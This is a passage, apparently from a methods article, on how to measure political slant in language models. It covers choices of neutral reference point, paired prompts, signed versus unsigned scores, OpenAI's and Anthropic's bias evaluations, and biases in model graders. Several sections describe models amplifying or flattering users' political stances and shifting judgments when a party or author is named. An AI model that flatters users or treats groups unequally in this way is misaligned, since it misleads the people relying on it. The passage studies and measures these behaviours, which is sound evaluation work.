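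The typical model's variance was 0.66 when voting on bills, which corresponds to a split of about 79 to 21, and 0.99 on Supreme Court cases, which is almost an even split. Aldahoul and colleagues suggest that models scatter their votes because the text of a bill or case seldom shows which side is conservative. Many cases also end in unanimous or nearly unanimous decisions, which reveal little about anyone's politics. Some of the apparent moderation may therefore have the same cause as Gemma 3 1B's score at the centre of the PCT.

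Strong positions on both sides can also average out. Aldahoul and colleagues replayed real users' political questions through several models and had three other models classify the answers. The classifiers labeled 20.4% of Grok 4.1 Fast's answers liberal and 13.4% conservative, compared with 12.8% and 6.5% of the original ChatGPT answers. The gap between liberal and conservative answers was 6 to 7 percentage points for both, but about a third of Grok's answers were liberal or conservative, compared with about a fifth of ChatGPT's.

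The order of the models can also change with the comparison group. GLM 5 Turbo was among the most conservative models when voting on bills and among the most liberal in the voter survey. As with Faulborn and colleagues' two questionnaires, moving zero cannot explain a change in order, so the model must have behaved differently on the two tasks.

The midpoint between the parties may not be where the median voter is. Aldahoul and colleagues also rescaled the survey so that the average strong Democrat scores 0 and the average strong Republican scores 1, which puts the median voter near 0.30. An auditor who treated 0.5, halfway between the two groups, as neutral would have to conclude that the median American voter leans left. A model at 0.4 would be left of that midpoint but right of the median voter.

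Chen, Elderson Nosti and their co-authors instead used parliamentary votes to place models on the economic and social scales of the Chapel Hill Expert Survey, on which political scientists had already rated many European parties. They fitted a regression that predicts these ratings from the parties' votes on motions, then applied it to the models' votes. When they left out one party at a time and predicted its rating with a regression fitted to the others, the votes explained 81% to 97% of the variance in the ratings.

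In the Netherlands, the models scored about 4 to 6 on the economic scale and 5 to 6 on the social one, close to the middle of the survey's 0-to-10 scales. The progressive Dutch parties score around 1 to 2 on the social scale. But the models voted most often with left-wing parties such as the Socialist Party and the Party for the Animals, and least often with the far-right PVV and FvD.

These results are compatible. The regression learned from only 14 Dutch parties, so it would probably place a model that voted unlike any of them near the middle. High agreement with left-wing parties could also have a non-political cause. If those parties vote for more motions than others, a model that tends to answer "for" will agree with them more often. Most of the models tested were small and often uncertain about their votes, so neither their central positions nor their agreement with the left is strong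 evidence about larger models.

The study also includes a comparison that does not require a political centre. The researchers recorded each model's vote on a motion with no party named, then attributed the same motion to each party in turn. Naming a right-wing or far-right party reduced support most consistently, especially in Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o-mini. The motion's text did not change, so its content cannot explain the drop. But a party's name may also be evidence of what a vaguely worded motion is meant to achieve.

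### Users' own judgments

Another approach lets the people who read the answers decide where zero is. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes a study by Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford. The Washington Post took its questions from this study, in which more than 10,000 Americans rated 24 models' answers to 30 questions. An answer is at zero when raters, on average, see no slant in it.

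On 18 of the 30 questions, raters saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a left slant in all eight companies' models, and Democrats saw one in seven companies' models. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, about four times that of Google's. Raters' average scores for Google and DeepSeek were statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

Rating by readers measures perceived slant, which matters for trust, and it works on ordinary written answers. But it assumes that readers notice what an answer leaves out, and its zero point depends on who the readers are. Suppose Republicans rate a model at -3 on average and Democrats rate it at +1. The average is -1 for a panel with equal numbers of each, but +0.2 for a panel of 80% Democrats and 20% Republicans.

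When every group of raters sees a slant in the same direction, changing the mix of raters cannot reverse the sign. In a later round of the study, which Hall describes in *AI's Political Architecture*, Democrats saw a left slant in three of the five major models and Republicans saw a stronger one, so a panel of Democrats and Republicans in any proportion would find a left slant in those three. All groups, including independents, rated answers higher in quality when they considered them unslanted.

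Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, asked whether people approve of an answer, and divided them by their position on the issue, not by party. Let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be the approval scores from the two sides. The neutral answer is the one that minimises

$$|s_1 - s_2|$$

among the answers that no alternative could improve for one side without losing approval from the other. Without that condition, a refusal that both sides disliked equally would count as neutral. If one answer gets 50% approval from each side and another gets 70% from each, only the second can qualify.

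In one study, 7,434 Americans gave 208,152 ratings of AI responses on 20 issues, such as abortion and gun control. The default answers of GPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama got more approval from the liberal side on average, while Grok's did not show an overall liberal lean. Answers with one short paragraph for each side most often came closest to the ideal. The two sides' approval of these answers differed by less than 5% on average, and people's approval of them was less than 10% below their approval of answers that argued only for their own side.

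Equal approval can be misleading if one side distrusts AI in general. Suppose an even-handed answer gets 75% approval from liberals and 65% from conservatives only because conservatives trust AI less. The auditor would record a liberal lean, and a developer could remove it only by tilting the answer to the right. The small approval gap for the balanced answers suggests this was not a large problem in this sample, but it might be in others.

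In Hall's later round, Grok was rated the most left-leaning of the major models, whereas Stray and colleagues found no overall liberal lean in it. Aldahoul and colleagues found Grok models the most conservative on average, though still left of most voters. The studies used different zeros, but they also used different versions of Grok and different questions, so the zeros may not explain the disagreement.

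### Evidence and expert consensus

On a factual question, an auditor can set zero at the answer the evidence best supports. The auditor lists factual claims, finds out what systematic reviews or experts conclude about each, and scores the model's departures to the left and right. This method assumes that the question has a factual answer and that the experts have it right.

An accurate model may then fail a test of balance. Suppose an auditor asks ten factual questions, and the evidence supports the left's preferred answer on seven and the right's on three. If the auditor counts which side prefers each answer, a model that gets every question right scores (3 - 7)/10, or -0.4. It would have to get two questions wrong to score zero. Measured against the evidence, the accurate model has no slant, and those two errors would make it lean right.

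The PCT includes a mild case of this conflict in its statement that astrology accurately explains many things. According to Debevc and colleagues' reconstruction, strongly rejecting the statement moves a respondent about 0.2 points or more from the centre, although the answer has little to do with politics.

Balance can also produce absurd answers. Hall recalls that in February 2024 Gemini was asked whether Elon Musk's meme tweets or Hitler had done more harm to society, and replied that it was up to each individual to decide. Hall argues that models should state a conclusion when the evidence is overwhelming and explain the competing views when the question turns on values, but acknowledges that it is very difficult to decide which questions the evidence has settled.

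Many political questions contain both kinds of disagreement. Experts might agree that a carbon tax reduces emissions and still disagree about whether the reduction is worth the cost. A consensus in favour of the tax would then partly reflect the experts' values, and an auditor who used it as zero would be treating those values as facts. Stray and colleagues mostly avoided this problem by asking about values, such as support for carbon taxes, rather than facts, such as whether the climate is changing. As a result, their standard is untested on questions where one side is wrong.

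An auditor can score factual claims for accuracy and report that result separately from slant on questions of value. The distinction matters in practice because the US executive order on federal AI contracts requires both truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. If an agency measured neutrality by balance alone, a model could fail the neutrality requirement by meeting the truth-seeking one.

### Can a declared standard replace neutrality?

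Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that the political spectrum has no neutral point to serve as a true zero, because moderate views are political positions too. They add that silence is not neutral either, since inaction favours whichever side is already stronger. An observer also cannot verify neutrality from its consequences, which are uncertain, or from a developer's intentions, which are hidden.

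They also argue that a model's answers vary at random, so a model that is neutral on average could still be biased in a single answer. This is true but does not affect the measurement of slant, which is an average. The argument about moderate views is much harder to answer. Every candidate for zero depends on a decision about whose opinions or judgments should count, and auditors cannot make that decision from data about the model.

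Following the philosopher Joseph Raz, Fisher and colleagues treat neutrality as a matter of degree and propose eight ways to approximate it, including presenting all reasonable views and labelling biased answers. These methods can conflict. Refusing to answer avoids taking a side but gives the user no information, and presenting every reasonable view requires someone to decide which views are reasonable.

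An auditor needs to declare which zero the audit uses, but does not need to show that it is neutral. For example, "This model is 2 points to the right of the average US voter on these questions" can be true or false whether or not the average voter is neutral. Stray and colleagues take a similar approach. They point out that nobody has argued that either the zero of a questionnaire or the distribution of public opinion is neutral, and they defend equal approval as a way to keep a source of information that both sides trust.

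Declaring a standard is enough to measure slant, but not to justify every conclusion drawn from the result. Calling the model in that example "biased" also implies that it ought to answer like the average voter, and that claim needs its own argument. As with topic weights, the auditor should choose the standard before seeing the results.

Reporting several reference points is safer than relying on one. *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models* (2026) compares the same ChatGPT and Copilot responses with people's media consumption, poll averages and the 2020 election results. These benchmarks also depend on how states are weighted, and the national figures give every state equal weight.

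If the sign is the same for every defensible zero, the auditor can report a direction without settling what counts as neutral. The model in the first table leans right on policing by all three standards, but its overall direction depends on which standard the auditor picks. In Aldahoul and colleagues' voter survey, roughly half of the models' positions on individual issues were to the left of the average strong Democrat, and only about 3% were to the right of the average strong Republican. Any zero between the two parties gives a left slant for that half, but the direction of most other positions can change with the choice of zero.

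## Paired prompts and scores that hide direction

An auditor who takes equal treatment as zero does not need a survey or a voting record. The auditor sends the model *paired prompts*, two requests that match in everything except the political side they take, and compares the responses. One might ask for an essay defending Democratic healthcare policy and the other for an essay defending Republican policy. If $h_L$ is the quality of the response to the left-wing request and $h_R$ the quality of the response to the right-wing one, the measurement is

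$$d = h_R - h_L$$

which is negative when the left-wing request gets the better response. The average of $d$ over many pairs is the model's slant relative to equal treatment.

Subtracting one paired score from the other removes any effect on quality that the two requests share. Suppose the model knows more about some topics than others, so average quality varies between topics with a standard deviation of 3 points. Answers on the same topic vary with a standard deviation of 1. If an auditor sends 100 left-wing requests on one set of topics and 100 right-wing requests on another, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 0.45. If the auditor sends both requests on each of the same 100 topics, the standard error is 0.14, provided the slant is the same on every topic.

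The weakness of paired prompts is that the two prompts may not match. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) includes two emotionally charged questions about the US border. The liberal one asks why the country funds "racist border militarization" while children die seeking asylum, and the conservative one asks why it doesn't use the military against an invasion. The first attacks an existing policy and the second proposes a new one, so a model with no slant might still answer them differently. The evidence for each side can also be unequal. If most studies favour one side of a question, an accurate model asked for research supporting each side will write a thinner answer for the other. Comparing two models on the same pairs cancels these mismatches if they affect both models equally, but a single model's score includes them.

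### What happens when the auditor drops the sign

Some evaluations record how unequal the two responses were but not which side got the better one. Such an unsigned score responds to noise as well as to slant. Suppose that a model has no slant, so that $d$ averages zero, and that $d$ follows a bell curve with standard deviation $s$. The positive and negative differences cancel in the signed average, but in the unsigned average they add up:

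$$E|d| = 2\int_0^\infty x\,\frac{1}{s\sqrt{2\pi}}\,e^{-x^2/2s^2}\,dx = s\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}} \approx 0.8\,s$$

If each answer has noise with a standard deviation of 1, the difference between two answers has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. The unslanted model therefore scores about 1.13. A new version with half the noise scores about 0.56, and its developer could report that bias had halved even though neither version had any slant.

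Adding more pairs does not help, because the average of $|d|$ settles at 1.13 rather than zero. Running each request more times lowers it, if the auditor averages the runs before comparing the two sides. With four runs of each request, the noise in each average is 0.5 and the same model scores 0.56. Two auditors could therefore publish very different figures for the same model only because they chose different numbers of runs.

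The table adds a model that responds better to left-wing requests, by 1 point on average. The last column shows another common unsigned score, the share of pairs in which the two responses are about equally good (here, within 2 points of each other).

| Slant | Noise in each answer | Average unsigned difference | Pairs within 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.13 | 84% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.56 | Over 99% |
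| -1 | 1 | 1.40 | 74% |
| -1 | 0.5 | 1.05 | 92% |

The steady model with a left slant scores better on both measures than the erratic model with no slant. An auditor who used either score to compare slant would wrongly rank the left-leaning model as less slanted.

### Getting the direction back

The simplest remedy is to report the signed average next to the unsigned one. The signed average is 0, 0, -1 and -1 for the four models in the table, regardless of the noise, and its standard error shrinks as the auditor adds pairs.

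The unsigned figure is still useful, because a signed average of zero can hide strong, opposing leans on different topics. But the auditor needs to subtract a baseline, such as the gap between answers to identical requests, which the Princeton team used in its audit of ChatGPT's memory. For the erratic but unslanted model, that gap is also 1.13, so the subtraction correctly gives zero.

Subtraction works less well when there is a slant. The two models with a slant of -1 are left with 0.27 and 0.49, so the noisier one looks less slanted. Squaring the differences avoids this. If $d_0$ is the difference between two answers to the same request, then

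$$E[d^2] - E[d_0^2] = (\text{slant}^2 + s^2) - s^2 = \text{slant}^2$$

and both models come out at 1. When the slant varies between topics, the result is the average of the squared slants. A model that favours the left by 3 points on half its topics and the right by 3 points on the rest would have a signed average of 0 and a squared result of 9, or 3 points after taking the square root. A model with no slant on any topic would score 0 on both.

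The baseline has to contain the same noise as the real pairs. Two requests from opposite sides differ in wording as well as politics, so a baseline of exact repeats would miss the noise from wording and capture only the randomness between runs. The auditor should therefore build each baseline pair from two paraphrases of the same request, using both left-wing and right-wing requests in case the model's responses vary more for one side.

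### OpenAI's evaluation

In October 2025 OpenAI described a test of about 500 prompts on 100 topics. Each topic has five questions, ranging from charged liberal through neutral to charged conservative. GPT-5 in its thinking mode grades each response from 0 (objective) to 1 (very biased) by looking for five faults:

- dismissing the user's political viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political stance
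- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more fully than the other
- refusing to answer without a good reason

The questions come in matched sets, but the grader scores each response separately, and the score measures the amount of bias without its direction. A model whose biased answers all tilt left can therefore score the same as one whose biased answers tilt left and right equally often.

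OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower on bias than earlier models, whose worst-case scores were 0.138 (o3) and 0.107 (GPT-4o). This is an improvement by OpenAI's definition, which counts a one-sided answer as a fault whichever side it takes. But the figure doesn't show how much of the reduction came from a smaller slant, because a model that sometimes strays left and sometimes right would also score lower if it became more consistent.

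The 30% is also hard to interpret because even the reference answers, which OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity, do not score zero. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they scored 0.04 and the model's score fell from 0.10 to 0.07. The model's score would have fallen by 30%, but the part above the reference level would have fallen by 50%. An auditor should therefore report the reference answers' score next to the model's.

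OpenAI's comparison of different kinds of prompt does give some information about direction. Neutral and mildly slanted questions produced little bias, charged ones produced a moderate amount, and charged liberal prompts had the largest effect. This could mean that the models go along with angry liberals more readily than with angry conservatives, which would be a left slant. The fault data are compatible with that explanation, because amplifying the user's stance is among the most frequent faults and dismissing the user is rare. But liberal prompts could also score higher because the answers resist the user, or because the prompts themselves are more provocative. To settle this, OpenAI would have to publish the scores for each combination of fault and prompt type, and report which side each biased answer favoured.

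OpenAI also applied the grader to a sample of real traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses show signs of political bias. That percentage is of all responses, including those about recipes and spreadsheets, and OpenAI attributes the low rate partly to the rarity of politically slanted questions. Röttger and colleagues found political content in about 2% of the chatbot prompts they filtered. If ChatGPT's traffic were similar and all the biased responses were to political prompts, up to 0.5% of political responses could be biased. If only 0.1% of the traffic were political, the limit would be 10%. A rate of 0.01% also amounts to 100,000 responses in every billion.

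The overall rate measures how often users in general run into the problem, but an auditor studying how ChatGPT treats political questions needs the rate among those questions.

### Anthropic's paired prompts

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses 1,350 pairs of prompts, one for each combination of 150 topics and nine kinds of task, such as persuasive essays, funny stories and assessments of evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 compares the two responses in each pair. For each model, the table gives the percentage of pairs that Sonnet 4.5 judged even-handed. The last column is 100 minus that percentage, which is the largest possible gap between the shares of pairs favouring each side.

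| Model | Tested with a system prompt | Even-handed pairs | Largest possible net tilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 97% | 3 points |
| Grok 4 | Yes | 96% | 4 points |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Yes | 95% | 5 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Yes | 94% | 6 points |
| GPT-5 | No | 89% | 11 points |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Yes | 66% | 34 points |

A high score therefore limits how large the slant can be, even though the score doesn't show its direction. At most 3% of Gemini's pairs can favour the left. Llama's result leaves much more room for a slant in either direction. Its roughly 459 uneven pairs could split equally, leaving no net tilt, or all favour one side, producing a very large one. GPT-5 was tested without a system prompt, which may partly explain its lower score. Anthropic acknowledges that system prompts can noticeably change the results and that the models' configurations were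 not fully comparable.

*Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, the documentation in Anthropic's public repository, explains how the score loses the direction of slant. The grader chooses between three options: response A is better, response B is better, or the two are similarly helpful. The software reads the probability the grader gives to each option's letter, keeps only the probability of "similarly helpful", and counts the pair as even-handed if that probability is above 0.5.

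This cut-off also weakens the limit in the table. Suppose the grader gives 60% to "similarly helpful" and 40% to "the left-wing request got the better response" on every pair. The model would count as even-handed on 100% of pairs despite a consistent lean. The limit covers only pairs the grader judged uneven, so it can miss small preferences below the cut-off.

A signed score would need only the two probabilities that the software discards:

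$$\text{signed score} = \text{average of } \big[P(\text{right better}) - P(\text{left better})\big]$$

In the example, it would be -0.4. The prompts and the grader's instructions are public, so an outside auditor can rerun the test and keep all three probabilities. The auditor would need to know which request in each pair comes from the left, and should show the grader each pair in both orders so that a preference for the first response is not mistaken for a political preference.

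The test also reports refusals, but Anthropic averages them over the two sides. A model that refuses 10% of right-wing requests and no left-wing ones therefore has the same 5% refusal rate as a model that refuses 5% of each. The even-handedness score should detect most one-sided refusals, since a refusal is rarely as helpful as an essay, but again it doesn't record which side was refused. If a model refuses both requests, the two equally unhelpful answers could be scored as even-handed, so the separate refusal rate is essential for detecting those cases.

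Paired prompts measure unequal help well. Unlike a questionnaire, they can detect a model that writes three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other, or one that adds disclaimers to only one side's essay. They also use requests that people plausibly make.

Paired prompts can miss flattery. A model that enthusiastically agreed with both liberals and conservatives would treat both sides equally, so it could pass Anthropic's test. It would do badly on OpenAI's, which penalises amplifying the user's stance. Anthropic's separate measure of how often responses acknowledge opposing views would give some warning. In the 2025 results, the highest figure on that measure was 46%, for Claude Opus 4.1.

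### Later scores for Claude

Anthropic has continued to publish these scores. *An update on our election safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) gives 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The system card for Claude Sonnet 5 (the safety report released with the model) places it within about a percentage point of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8. It also notes that a small change to the grading set-up slightly altered the scores of earlier models. A one-point difference between documents therefore means little.

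Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) describes an improvement over Opus 4.8, mainly on requests to argue for a position. Opus 4.8 had more often given one side a fuller treatment or attached disclaimers to only one side. That description fits either a consistent political lean or an inconsistency that affected both sides equally.

Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports the largest change. Without a system prompt, Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3%, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5, and its refusal rate fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. The number of uneven pairs fell from about 69 to about 23. Whatever the cause, the largest possible net tilt among such pairs fell from 5.1 points to 1.7, which is good evidence that the model now rarely tilts enough for the grader to call a pair uneven.

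Counting how many of the remaining 23 pairs favored each side would show whether the differences lean one way. If chance alone decided which side got the better response, and the pairs were independent, a split of 17 to 6 or more would occur only about 3% of the time. A split of 12 to 11 would suggest ordinary variation between answers. Reporting the count would add one line to the system card.

Anthropic already reports the direction of demographic bias. The same system cards include a benchmark on stereotypes about age, race, gender and other attributes. Scores are positive when the model's errors follow stereotypes and negative when they go against them. On questions where the text supplies the answer, Anthropic reported +1.93% for Sonnet 5 and -1.80% for Mythos 5. Without the signs, the two models would look almost identical, although their errors lean in opposite directions.

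### Weighting direction by consistency

Peng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Partisan Leaning*, tried to put direction and consistency into a single number. They asked 43 models survey questions on abortion, immigration and other divisive subjects, ten times each, and classified every answer as pro-Democratic, pro-Republican or neutral. With the sign reversed so that left is negative, the first part of their score is

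$$D = \frac{N_{\text{Rep}} - N_{\text{Dem}}}{N_{\text{total}}}$$

The second part is the *entropy* of the answers, a measure of how evenly they spread over the three categories. If $p_i$ is the share of answers in category $i$, then

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i \qquad\qquad W = D\left(1 - \frac{H}{\log_2 3}\right)$$

Entropy is 0 when every answer falls in one category and $\log_2 3$, about 1.58, when the answers split evenly among the three categories. The weighted score $W$ therefore equals $D$ for a perfectly consistent model and shrinks towards zero as the answers spread across categories.

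Peng and colleagues introduced the weighting because a model that gives Democratic and Republican answers equally often gets a $D$ of zero, which they call artificially neutral. But zero correctly describes the model's average, and the weighting leaves it unchanged because zero multiplied by anything is still zero. The weighting changes only the scores of models that lean one way, as three invented sets of answers show.

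| Model | Democratic | Neutral | Republican | $D$ | $W$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 20% | 80% | 0% | -0.20 | -0.11 |
| F | 60% | 20% | 20% | -0.40 | -0.05 |
| F at temperature zero | 100% | 0% | 0% | -1.00 | -1.00 |

Model F has twice the lean of model E but half the weighted score. The weighted score makes an erratic model look neutral, whereas an unsigned score makes it look biased. The weighted score is also very sensitive to temperature. If F always gave its most likely answer, its weighted score would move from almost zero to the end of the scale, while $D$ would change by a factor of 2.5.

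Peng and colleagues acknowledge that a score near zero may reflect neutrality or inconsistency. Among the 41 models they could score, all released in 2023 and 2024, $W$ ranged from +0.39 for Gemma 2 27B to -1.00 for Claude 3 Sonnet and InternLM2.5 20B, and averaged -0.23. They classified 12 of the models as centre-right, 19 as centre-left and 10 as left-leaning. A model in one of the two middle groups could have a mild, steady lean or a much stronger one that its inconsistent answers hide.

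Refusals complicate the other end of the scale. Peng and colleagues treated them as missing, and closed models gave a valid answer 45% of the time on average, compared with 76% for open models. A model that refused nine times and gave one Democratic answer would have an entropy of zero and a weighted score of -1.00, the same as a model that gave ten Democratic answers. Reporting $D$, the entropy and the number of valid answers separately would distinguish these two models from each other, and E from F.

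## Errors added by the grader

An auditor can score a multiple-choice answer with a fixed key, but a grader has to read a free-text answer and decide which side it favours. A Washington Post reporter did this by hand for the newspaper's test, while most large audits use a language model. Both kinds of grader add random error and can also have a slant of their own.

A grader has a slant if it makes one kind of mistake more often than the opposite one. Suppose that 20% of a model's answers give only the left's case, 20% give only the right's and 60% are balanced. The grader labels every one-sided answer correctly, but it labels 10% of the balanced answers as left and 2% as right. The audit then reports 20 + 6 = 26% left and 20 + 1.2 = 21.2% right, a net lean of 4.8 points to the left in a model that has none. With 1,000 independent answers, the standard error of the net lean is 2.2 points,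 so the false result is barely statistically significant.

The size of the error also depends on the model. If another model gives 5% left, 5% right and 90% balanced answers, the same grader labels 14% left and 6.8% right, a lean of 7.2 points. The more balanced model looks more slanted because it has more balanced answers for the grader to mislabel. Using the same grader for every model therefore does not guarantee that its errors cancel when the models are compared.

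Errors of this size could matter in real audits. The graders in Aldahoul and colleagues classified 12.8% of ChatGPT's answers as liberal, 6.5% as conservative and 80.8% as neutral. They would have produced the same figures if the true shares were 6.5% on each side and they mislabelled about 7% of the neutral answers as liberal and none as conservative. Nothing suggests that the graders did this, but an auditor would need their error rates to rule it out.

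### Slant that researchers have measured in model graders

Khetan and Khetan chose three graders from across the political range of the models they had tested: Grok-4.1 as the rightmost, GPT-4.1-mini as the leftmost and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in between. If each grader's own lean caused its errors, Grok and GPT should have misjudged the control response, which was meant to be balanced, in opposite directions. But the graders' scores for it averaged -15.5 with a standard deviation of only 1.6, so either the graders shared an error or the control was not balanced.

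If the left-wing and right-wing controls were mirror images, the midpoint of their scores, +6.1, would suggest that the graders lean slightly right instead. An auditor would need dozens of control texts of each kind to learn how the error varies from text to text.

In *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025) inserted the names of 1,319 politicians into the same 450 sentences and asked seven models, in six languages, how positive each sentence was about the politician. The models were biased in favour of left-wing politicians and against far-right ones. The bias was stronger and more consistent in larger models, so choosing a more capable grader may not make the grading fairer.

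Graders can agree on the direction of a bias and still disagree about its size. In *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), every model grader found more bias in Grokipedia, xAI's online encyclopedia, than in Wikipedia, but some were much stricter than others. Their pairwise agreement, measured by kappa (0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement), ranged from 0.36 to 0.62.

### Why agreement is weak evidence

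Anthropic compared its paired-prompt grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, with two other models. When judging whether a pair was even-handed, Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 92% of the time and with Claude Opus 4.1 94% of the time. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other 85% of the time. Anthropic concluded that its results did not depend strongly on the choice of grader.

Some of that agreement is due to chance. Sonnet 4.5 judged about 90% of all pairs even-handed, and two graders who each gave that label to a random 90% of pairs would agree on 82% of them. Agreement of 92% is therefore only a little over halfway from chance to perfect agreement.

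Shared errors also raise agreement. Suppose two graders are each right 92% of the time. If their errors are independent, they agree on 0.92² + 0.08², or about 85% of items. If they make exactly the same errors, they agree on 100%, although neither is more accurate. Models might therefore agree more often than people do because they are more accurate, because they make the same mistakes, or both.

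*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found that language models used as graders often make the same errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each picked the better of two responses 91% to 93% of the time, but they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent graders would be. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, so by the design-effect formula the three graders are equivalent to 3/(1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4, independent ones. Using graders from different companies didn't help much, since their errors were about as correlated as those of three Gemini models. The graders were judging general response quality, so the figures may differ for political slant.

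*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also found that automated graders agreed with each other more than with human labels, even when the graders came from different vendors and worked in different ways. Shared training data is one possible explanation. Another is that the human raters followed conventions that were not in the instructions.

A correlation between graders is even less informative about a shared slant. Anthropic correlated the overall scores that different graders gave the audited models:

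| Measure | Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1 | Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Even-handedness | Over 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Opposing views | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Refusals | 0.91 | 0.82 |

If one grader had scored every model 5 points higher, none of these correlations would change. The check by Fu and colleagues has the same limitation. The average score from their three model graders correlated at 0.63 with human ratings of 100 responses, but the graders could have placed every response too far left without lowering that figure. The three human raters were also volunteers from the researchers' lab.

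The appendix to Anthropic's study shows that two graders, GPT-5 and Claude, applied different definitions of even-handedness. On a subsample of 250 prompts, their ratings differed most for Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair as even-handed when one response only said that the issue was complex and people disagreed about it. It also accepted some pairs in which both responses were helpful but one argued its case much better. Claude rated such pairs as uneven. GPT-5's token probabilities are also not available, so Anthropic could not match the two graders' cut-offs exactly. Averaging the ratings would only produce a compromise between the two definitions, so the auditor has to decide which one the audit should use and rewrite the grading instructions to match.

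### Hiding who wrote the answer

A grader that is told who wrote a text may judge it differently. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models write 4,800 statements on controversial subjects. The same models then rated their agreement with each statement under ten conditions, which named different authors or none, for a total of 192,000 ratings. With no author named, average agreement was above 90%. When the prompt attributed the statements to a person from China, DeepSeek's agreement fell by 6 points overall and by 24 points on international politics. Its agreement with one statement supporting Taiwan's independence was 85% when the author was "a person" and 0% when the author was "a person from China".

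An auditor should remove the model's name and any other identifying phrase from each answer, and shuffle the answers of all the models together. Human graders need the same precaution. *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (2024) cites a 2018 study in which human coders relied on party labels when judging political statements.

A model may still have an advantage with a related grader when its name is hidden. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that graders overrate models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company or family, because they mark wrong answers as correct when they would have made the same mistakes. An auditor can reduce this problem by choosing a grader from a company whose models are not in the audit, as *Poli-Bias* did.

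### Swapping the sides and regrading

An auditor can also test how a grader reads the content. Suppose an answer praises a Democratic senator's record and criticises a Republican's. The auditor swaps the names and parties, leaves everything else unchanged, and has the grader score both versions. If $s$ is the score of the original and $s'$ the score of the swapped version, then

$$\text{grader's lean} = \frac{s+s'}{2} \qquad\qquad \text{corrected score} = \frac{s-s'}{2}$$

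An unslanted grader would give the two versions equal and opposite scores. If the original scores -5 and the swapped version +1, the grader's lean is -2 and the corrected score is -3.

This works only if the swapped text mirrors the original and the grader shifts both versions by the same amount. Swapping real politicians can make a true statement false, which may change the grader's score. Invented names avoid this problem, and Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu found that fictional but plausible names made the models' judgments somewhat more reliable. Policy arguments are harder to mirror. For example, swapping the sides in an essay on abortion changes the evidence as well as the conclusion.

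### Placing an answer between two reference texts

In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave the grader two reference texts for each of roughly 500 topics. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote both, one with a subtle left-wing spin and one with a subtle right-wing spin. The grader scored a model's answer from 1 (as left-wing as the left text) to 5 (as right-wing as the right text), with 3 as the balanced midpoint. Phan and colleagues used the scores to train a model, but an auditor could subtract 3 from them to get a signed slant.

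The reference texts give every grader the same two fixed points, so scores depend less on where each grader would otherwise place the centre. But the scale's zero point now depends on the texts. If the left text's true position is -4 and the right text's is +8, the midpoint is at +2 and a neutral answer looks left-wing. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained on lopsided reference texts would learn a skewed idea of balance.

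They therefore compared four models as writers of the reference texts. A model grader judged almost all the pairs from Gemini, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.3 different enough to use, but only 45% of those from GPT-5.5. About 2% of GPT-5.5's supposedly right-wing texts leaned left or refused the task, while none of its left-wing texts leaned right or refused. This check shows that the two texts in a pair differ, but not that they are equally far from the centre. An auditor could have people from both parties rate the reference texts before using them.

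### Crossing graders with models

If several graders score the same answers from several models, the auditor can separate differences between graders from differences between models. Phan and colleagues did this with four graders and eight models. Their measure, sentiment consistency, rates how even a model's rhetoric is across matched subjects such as Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan. Higher percentages mean more even treatment. The table shows five of the models and the average for all eight.

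| Model tested | Graded by GPT-5.5 | By Gemini 3.1 Pro | By Claude Opus 4.7 | By DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5 | 37.9 | 44.4 | 36.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3 | 33.1 | 44.8 | 37.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0 | 26.8 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.2 | 28.7 | 37.5 | 29.8 |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2 | 29.8 | 32.0 | 24.1 |
| Average of all eight | 36.2 | 32.2 | 39.7 | 31.8 |

Claude was the most lenient grader, giving scores about 8 points higher than DeepSeek's. To see whether a grader favours a particular model, the auditor adds the model's average to the grader's average and subtracts the overall average. The result is the score to expect if the grader is equally strict with every model. All four graders scored their own model above this, but only by 0.7 to 1.5 points.

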